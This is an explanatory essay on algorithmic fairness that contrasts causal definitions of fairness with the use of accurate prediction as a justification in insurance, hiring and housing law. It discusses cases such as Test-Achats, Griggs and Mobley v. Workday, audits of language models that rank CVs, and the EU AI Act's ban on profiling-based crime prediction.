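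Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so a causal diagram that showed them as effects of Catholicism would be mistaken. If all Catholics started going to temple on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category likewise consists partly of patterns such as the association of mathematics with men. On this view, asking how Berkeley would treat women if as many women as men applied to study mathematics involves imagining a world in which being a woman means something different.

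They use an example about earlobes to explain why they think this matters morally. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and perhaps unkind. But this differs from the kind of discrimination people worry about with sex, because society does not sort people by their earlobes. If it did, and steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be a different kind of wrong. A diagram that separates sex from its social consequences leaves out what makes sex discrimination distinctive.

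Kusner and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They regard "race" in a diagram as shorthand for many more specific events, some of which people can change. For example, researchers have sent employers CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, which changes the race the employer perceives. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) also mentions perceived race as a way around some of the difficulties. Anyone with access to a hiring model could run the same experiment on it.

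This reply defends a narrower test than the one Kusner and colleagues proposed. Changing the name on a CV does not change the applicant's grades, so it can reveal prejudice in the decision but not the effect of worse schools. To include that effect, a developer could add schools to the diagram and ask how an applicant would have scored at a better-funded one. That question makes sense even if race is not a separable cause, but the developer would no longer have a single test for the influence of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann instead propose drawing diagrams of what makes up a social category. They accept that people would still need a moral theory to decide which treatment of the category is wrong, and they do not explain how to turn such a diagram into a prediction.

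### Policies that satisfy the definition but produce worse results

Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that enforcing a causal definition of fairness can have consequences that few people would want, even if the diagram is right and everyone accepts it. They studied definitions that limit the effect of race on decisions, including counterfactual and path-based fairness, and definitions that compare what would happen to people under different decisions. One definition of the second kind requires that, among applicants who would graduate if admitted, a college admit the same share from every racial group.

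For most of these definitions and almost every possible population, a policy that meets the definition is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning there is another feasible policy that every decision-maker in a certain class would prefer. In a simulation of 100,000 college applicants, each definition led to an admissions policy that the college could have replaced with one that produced more graduates and a more diverse student body.

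Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result in this simulation, forcing the college to admit people by lottery. This happens because the college sees only race and a test score, and race affects the score by different amounts for different people. Let *m* be the highest chance of admission that the policy gives to anyone. An applicant with that chance might have had any score if their race had been different, and the definition requires the average chance across those possible scores to be *m*. Since nobody's chance is above *m*, everyone of the other race must have a chance of exactly *m*. Repeating the argument shows that every applicant must have this same chance.

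In an invented case, a college has 100 places for 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and 60% of each group would graduate. A lottery would admit about 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, and about 60 of the 100 would graduate. If the college instead chose 55 applicants from group A and 45 from group B who each had a 90% chance of graduating, it would have about 90 graduates and would admit more students from group B than the lottery would.

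The lottery result assumes that the effect of group membership on scores varies between applicants. In the earlier law school example, being in group B instead lowered everyone's score by exactly 10 points. A school could then admit people from group A with at least 165 and people from group B with at least 155, and nobody's result would depend on their group. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect such uniform effects to be rare. A college's records could fit either a uniform or a varying effect, because nobody observes the score that an applicant would have had in the other group.

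The broader theorem also applies only to some decision-makers. In the college example, they all want more graduates and differ only in how much they value diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for unequal schooling to affect admissions might be willing to have fewer students graduate to prevent it. The theorem shows that following this principle involves a trade-off, but not that the principle is mistaken. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) likewise concludes that causal fairness almost always reduces a decision's usefulness by the decision-maker's own measure, though it cites research that found negligible trade-offs in practice under other definitions of fairness.

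### The social science that a causal test needs

According to Hullman, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in a talk that causal methods bring conceptual elegance to machine learning but seldom solve its hard problems. They require assumptions that nobody can properly support when a model has many inputs and the data are observational. Researchers must still answer a very hard social science question, such as how much of a gap in grades comes from unequal schools. Hullman largely agrees, but thinks it is still worth trying to state how the data arose, even if this only clarifies what is difficult.

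Lipton is right that a causal test cannot certify a system as fair, but the test can still be useful. The college in the admissions example has to state that it treats the choice of department as legitimate, and a rejected applicant can challenge this with evidence that teachers steered women away from certain subjects. If the college reported only that its model was 90% accurate, she would not know that it had made this assumption. The college can also try several causal diagrams. If the applicant's rejection would be unfair under every plausible one, the college has a strong reason to change its decision, even though it cannot prove which diagram is correct.

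A system could pass the test under every diagram and still be unfair. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Fazelpour and Lipton describe a judge who denies parole to everyone without considering their cases. No prisoner would have fared better with a different race or sex, so the decisions are counterfactually fair, but the judge has still wronged every prisoner who deserved parole.

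## Insurance and hiring rules that accept prediction as justification

A causal test of fairness requires assumptions that nobody can fully check, but insurers still have to set prices and employers have to choose staff. Lawmakers and professional bodies have therefore had to decide when a good prediction is enough to justify a decision. American insurance rules come closest to accepting prediction on its own.

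### Actuarial fairness and Standard No. 12

Actuaries estimate how much insurers will have to pay in claims. Under the idea known as actuarial fairness, each customer should pay the expected cost of covering people like them. If *C* is the cost of a customer's claims and *X* stands for the characteristics that the insurer uses, the fair price before expenses and profit is

premium(*x*) = E[*C* | *X* = *x*].

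The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12* (2005) guides American actuaries in sorting customers into risk classes. Under the standard, rates are equitable if the differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost, and it notes that people often say "fair" instead of "equitable". An actuary can justify using a characteristic by showing that costs correlate with it, and "it is not necessary for the actuary to establish a cause and effect relationship".

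This professional rule is close to steps 1 and 4 of the theory-free argument. But it is narrower, because its definition of "fair" covers only rates and actuaries must also obey the law. The standard also allows actuaries to use theory. They may rely on expert opinion, and they may assume without specific proof that people with very poor uncorrected eyesight are riskier drivers.

The profession's main reason for pricing by risk is adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave because the price is too high for their risk. Suppose that 100 people aged 30 are expected to cost $100 each, and 100 people aged 60 are expected to cost $300 each. An insurer that ignores age must charge everyone $200. If half of the younger people leave, the average cost of the remaining customers rises to $233, and the higher price drives out more of the young. The standard cites nineteenth-century life insurance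 societies that ignored age and failed.

A proposed revision would require slightly more theory. Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification*, a draft open for comment until May 2024, an actuary would need a "rational explanation" that the link between a characteristic and the risk is not obscure, irrelevant or arbitrary, but would still not have to demonstrate causation. The draft also directs actuaries to consider unintended bias, and it drops the sentence defining equitable rates by expected cost from its recommended practices. In June 2026 the board still listed the revision as an unadopted draft, so the 2005 text remained in force. That month the Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *Bias considerations within Standards of Practice Part 1000* (2026) said that Canada's standards also needed more explicit guidance on bias.

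### Credit scores and car insurance

Many American insurers base prices partly on credit-based insurance scores, calculated from people's records of borrowing and repayment. A missed credit card payment does not cause a car crash, so these scores are the usual example of a predictor without an obvious causal link to the risk.

In a 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Trade Commission analysed car insurance data from five companies and found that credit-based insurance scores predicted claims. Adding the scores to a model with other standard risk factors raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10.0% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%. To test whether the scores were just proxies for race, the commission estimated the link between scores and claims again, controlling for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. The link should have disappeared if the scores predicted claims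 only because they stood in for race, but the increases in predicted risk fell only to 8.9% and 3.5%.

Only about a tenth of the increase for Black customers came from scores acting as a proxy for race, which is good evidence that the scores contain other information about claims. The commission also tried and failed to build a score that predicted as well with smaller gaps between racial groups. One commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented, partly because the insurers had supplied the data voluntarily.

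It could not determine why people with low scores cost more to insure. Perhaps people who are careful with money also drive carefully. Or perhaps people who are short of money claim for small dents that others would repair at their own expense, and so cost the insurer more without driving any worse. Actuarial fairness treats the two explanations alike, but many people would think only the first justifies a higher price.

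Expected cost does not determine which characteristics an insurer should use either. Suppose an insurer has 500 customers with poor credit and 500 with good credit. Long-distance drivers cost $800 a year, short-distance drivers cost $400, and nothing else affects the cost. Of the customers with poor credit, 300 drive long distances, compared with 200 of those with good credit.

| | Price based on credit | Price based on distance |
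|---|---|---|
| Poor credit, long distance | $640 | $800 |
| Poor credit, short distance | $640 | $400 |
| Good credit, long distance | $560 | $800 |
| Good credit, short distance | $560 | $400 |

Both sets of prices bring in $600,000, and both match the average cost of each class the insurer has defined. But a person with poor credit who rarely drives pays $240 more when the insurer uses credit to set prices, because other people with poor credit drive a lot. That person can reasonably object to paying for a trait that causes no risk.

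Insurers can answer that they often cannot observe the real cause. If this insurer could not measure distance and the law forbade it to use credit, everyone would pay $600, and customers with good credit would pay $40 more than their group costs to insure. Outsiders can also check a correlation. A regulator can look up whether customers with low scores made more claims, whereas a convincing causal explanation can be false, and an underwriter's hunch about someone's character is even harder to audit. Standard No. 12 limits such hunches with its guidance that characteristics should rest on verifiable facts.

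This answer is strong when the only alternative is a guess, but weaker when an insurer could measure the cause of risk at reasonable cost, as many now can by recording how far a customer drives. Knowing that a factor causes risk would still not settle every dispute over using it to set prices. Most people accept that life insurance should cost more for old people, who cannot control their age, but American law forbids health insurers to set prices by genetic information, even though genes cause disease.

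California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not let car insurers use credit scores, while most other states do. The debate over credit scores extends to home insurance. According to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2026), the Consumer Federation of America presented evidence to state regulators in December 2025 on how much a credit score changes the price of home insurance.

### Laws that limit accurate predictors

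A 2004 European Union directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but it let national governments make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Young men, for example, paid more for car insurance because they had more accidents than young women. In *Test-Achats* (2011), a case brought by a Belgian consumer organisation, the EU Court of Justice struck down the exception from 21 December 2012.

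The court did not dispute that sex predicts claims. It reasoned that the directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes and aimed at equal premiums, so an exception with no time limit contradicted that aim. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, had offered a broader argument, closer to the causal objection. She said that many of the differences in risk between men and women come from how people live and work, and that sex is merely a convenient stand-in for those factors.

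American law had reached a similar result for employer pensions. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles pension scheme that deducted about 15% more from women's pay than from men's because women live longer on average. The court accepted the statistic but held the higher deductions unlawful, because employment law protects individuals and many women do not live longer than the average man.

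Banning one predictor leaves others that correlate with it. The European Commission's guidelines on *Test-Achats* let insurers keep using factors such as a car's engine size, provided these are risk factors in their own right. The economist Stephen McDonald studied British car insurance after the ruling and found that prices for young drivers had shifted in line with the sex ratio of their occupations. A young man in a mostly male trade could therefore still pay more, even though the insurer no longer used his sex directly. Whether this defeats the ruling depends on whether occupation itself affects risk, which can't be determined from prices alone.

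Colorado's law SB21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers from using outside data about consumers, such as credit records or purchases, or models that use such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. The state's insurance commissioner must make rules requiring insurers to test for this discrimination. A worse outcome for a protected group counts as unfair only if it exceeds what a reasonable correlation with losses and costs would explain. On a natural reading, a model that charges a group 10% more could be lawful if the group's claims cost 10% more, but not if they cost 4% more. Insurers must therefore check their predictions group by group, but they don't have to show what causes the losses.

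Testing by race is difficult because insurers usually don't record it. In a 2023 draft rule for life insurance, Colorado's regulators proposed that insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. An insurer would investigate further if approval rates differed between racial groups by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

### Disparate impact and the defence that a test predicts

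American discrimination law distinguishes treating people differently because of a protected attribute from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice burdens one group more than another. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a school diploma or passing scores on general tests for jobs that employees without either were already doing well, and the requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. The court held that good intentions did not excuse requirements unrelated to job performance.

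In the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, federal agencies set out in detail how an employer can use prediction to defend a hiring test. Suppose that 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women pass a test. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's, and the guidelines generally treat anything below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. One way the employer can then defend the test is to show that scores correlate with how well people do the job. As in insurance, nobody has to show that the ability the test measures causes good work.

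A weak correlation can be statistically significant if the sample is large. With 1,000 employees, a correlation of 0.07 between test scores and performance would be significant at the usual 5% level, but the scores would account for only about half of 1% of the variation in performance. Under the guidelines, agencies will look closely at a weak correlation from a large study if the test has a large adverse impact. The guidelines also tell employers to check the performance measure for anything that unfairly changes one group's scores. If supervisors underrate women, for example, a test that predicts their ratings accurately will reproduce the error, much as the hospital algorithm reproduced unequal spending.

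A valid test can still be unlawful if the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves its needs and does less harm. Hiring law thus accepts prediction as a justification, but the justification also depends on what the test predicts and on the available alternatives.

### The attempt to protect models in housing

In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed much stronger protection against disparate-impact claims for landlords, lenders and home insurers that used predictive models. A defendant could defeat a claim in any of three ways. It could show that the model predicted a valid outcome, such as credit risk, and that none of the main inputs was a substitute or close proxy for a protected attribute. It could show that a recognised outside company maintained the model and set the industry standard. Or it could present a neutral expert's finding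 that the model was statistically sound and free of such proxies.

The three defences would have brought the law close to the full theory-free argument by excusing a discriminatory result if the model was accurate and used no suspicious inputs. The hospital score shows why this approach is weak. Its fault was in the label, which the proposed defences hardly required anyone to examine. A landlord who bought a standard model could also have escaped liability without knowing how it worked.

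HUD's September 2020 final rule dropped the three defences for models but kept a more general defence for practices that predict an outcome of valid interest. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the rule the day before it was due to take effect. In 2023 HUD restored its 2013 rule, which had no special defence for predictions.

### The retreat from disparate impact up to late 2026

The second Trump administration is trying to remove disparate impact from federal enforcement, which goes beyond protecting models. Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14281 directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as they can, on the ground that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact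 Liability* reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

HUD (2026) followed in January by proposing to delete its fair housing rules on disparate impact and leave the question to the courts. In August, it proposed similar deletions from its rules for recipients of HUD funds. Neither proposal would change the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate impact claims. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that deleting the rules would still make the law's protections harder to enforce.

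The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment law, is moving in the same direction. According to Ogletree, a law firm, the commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. The same month, the commission voted to withdraw its 2012 advice on applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In that advice, the commission had warned that a blanket ban on such applicants could have a disparate impact by race.

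Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, so the commission cannot abolish it. The law firm Littler reminds employers that people can still bring such claims under federal and state law. Withdrawing the guidelines would leave the prediction defence in place but remove the agencies' explanation of what counts as a good prediction, so judges would have to decide more of that themselves.

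The commission has also proposed to stop requiring employers to report the make-up of their workforces. According to Seyfarth, another law firm, Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that employers and investigators need this data to analyze disparate impact and to study whether a test is valid. Without it, neither can easily check whether a model works equally well for different groups.

### Mobley v. Workday

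Much has to happen in a lawsuit over hiring software before a court considers whether the software predicts anything, as the most prominent American case shows. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used it. Dorrian's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed.

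The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match. The tool extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The order allowed lawyers to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then join the age claim.

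Workday's public defence resembles step 2 of the theory-free argument. In a statement to Fortune (2025), the company said that its AI looks only at qualifications and is not trained to use "or even identify" traits such as race, age or disability. But other facts in an application can reveal these traits. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives the example of Morehouse College, a historically Black college on Mobley's CV. The plaintiffs also say that the AI learns what makes an applicant desirable from employers' existing staff, and so may copy past bias. Workday disputes this.

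Workday also told the court that it does not "assess or predict applicants' likelihood of success in a role". Lin found this hard to reconcile with the company's own descriptions of its products. The statement also conflicts with the prediction defence, since a company that denies predicting performance cannot easily justify a disparity by saying that it predicts performance well. The employers would need their own evidence that a "strong" match leads to good work.

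In June 2026 Lin again refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The plaintiffs did not ask for permission to bring a class action until 14 September, although some news reports took the June ruling as granting it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027.

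The dispute is now mostly about causes. The plaintiffs must show that a specific practice caused a disparity, whereas an employer defending a test needs only a correlation with performance. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison weakens any inference from rejections alone, but it does not show whether the features lowered older applicants' chances relative to younger ones. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, which Workday says is because the data it handed over does not include it.

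A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. According to figures that BIN 1230 attributes to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of success, roughly one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. Real chances vary widely between people, so many applicants would have long runs of rejections even without discrimination. A useful test would compare the scores of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications.

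### Audits of language models that read CVs

Researchers can run such tests themselves on language models, using CVs that differ only in the name. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan did this in 2024 with three models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%.

Later audits found different patterns. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues gave five widely used chatbot models about 361,000 invented CVs. The models scored women higher than men with the same qualifications, but scored Black men lower than white men. The same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that models that seemed unbiased in simple tests began to favour Black and female candidates when the instructions included realistic details about the employer, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

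The direction of the bias depends on the model and the instructions, so an employer cannot rely on someone else's audit. Developers have also since replaced most of these models.

These audits do not measure whether the people a model prefers would do the job better, so they cannot support or refute the prediction defence. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits comparing selection rates or scores by sex and race. The law likewise does not require evidence that a tool predicts job performance, and its required comparisons leave out age, the subject of the largest group of claims against Workday.

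### The European ban on predicting crime from profiles

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act has prohibited AI systems, however accurate, that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's introductory text lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. A system that judged criminality only from a face would also fall under the ban.

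The stated reason is the presumption of innocence, under which the authorities should judge people on what they have done. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, an investigator with evidence of a suspect's payments could use software to analyse them, but could not start with a list of people whose debts and addresses resemble those of past offenders.

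The word "solely" allows some risk scores. The Act has a separate high-risk category for systems that help police assess the risk of offending or reoffending without relying solely on profiling. A parole forecast that officials consider alongside a prisoner's conduct and an interview would probably belong there. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee and override it. The same category includes software for choosing job applicants and for pricing life and health insurance, so the EU regulates predictions in those fields instead of banning them.

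The ban mostly does not cover forecasts about places. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, police may generally predict where crimes will occur as long as they do not use the result to profile individuals. Such a forecast can still reproduce errors in arrest records.
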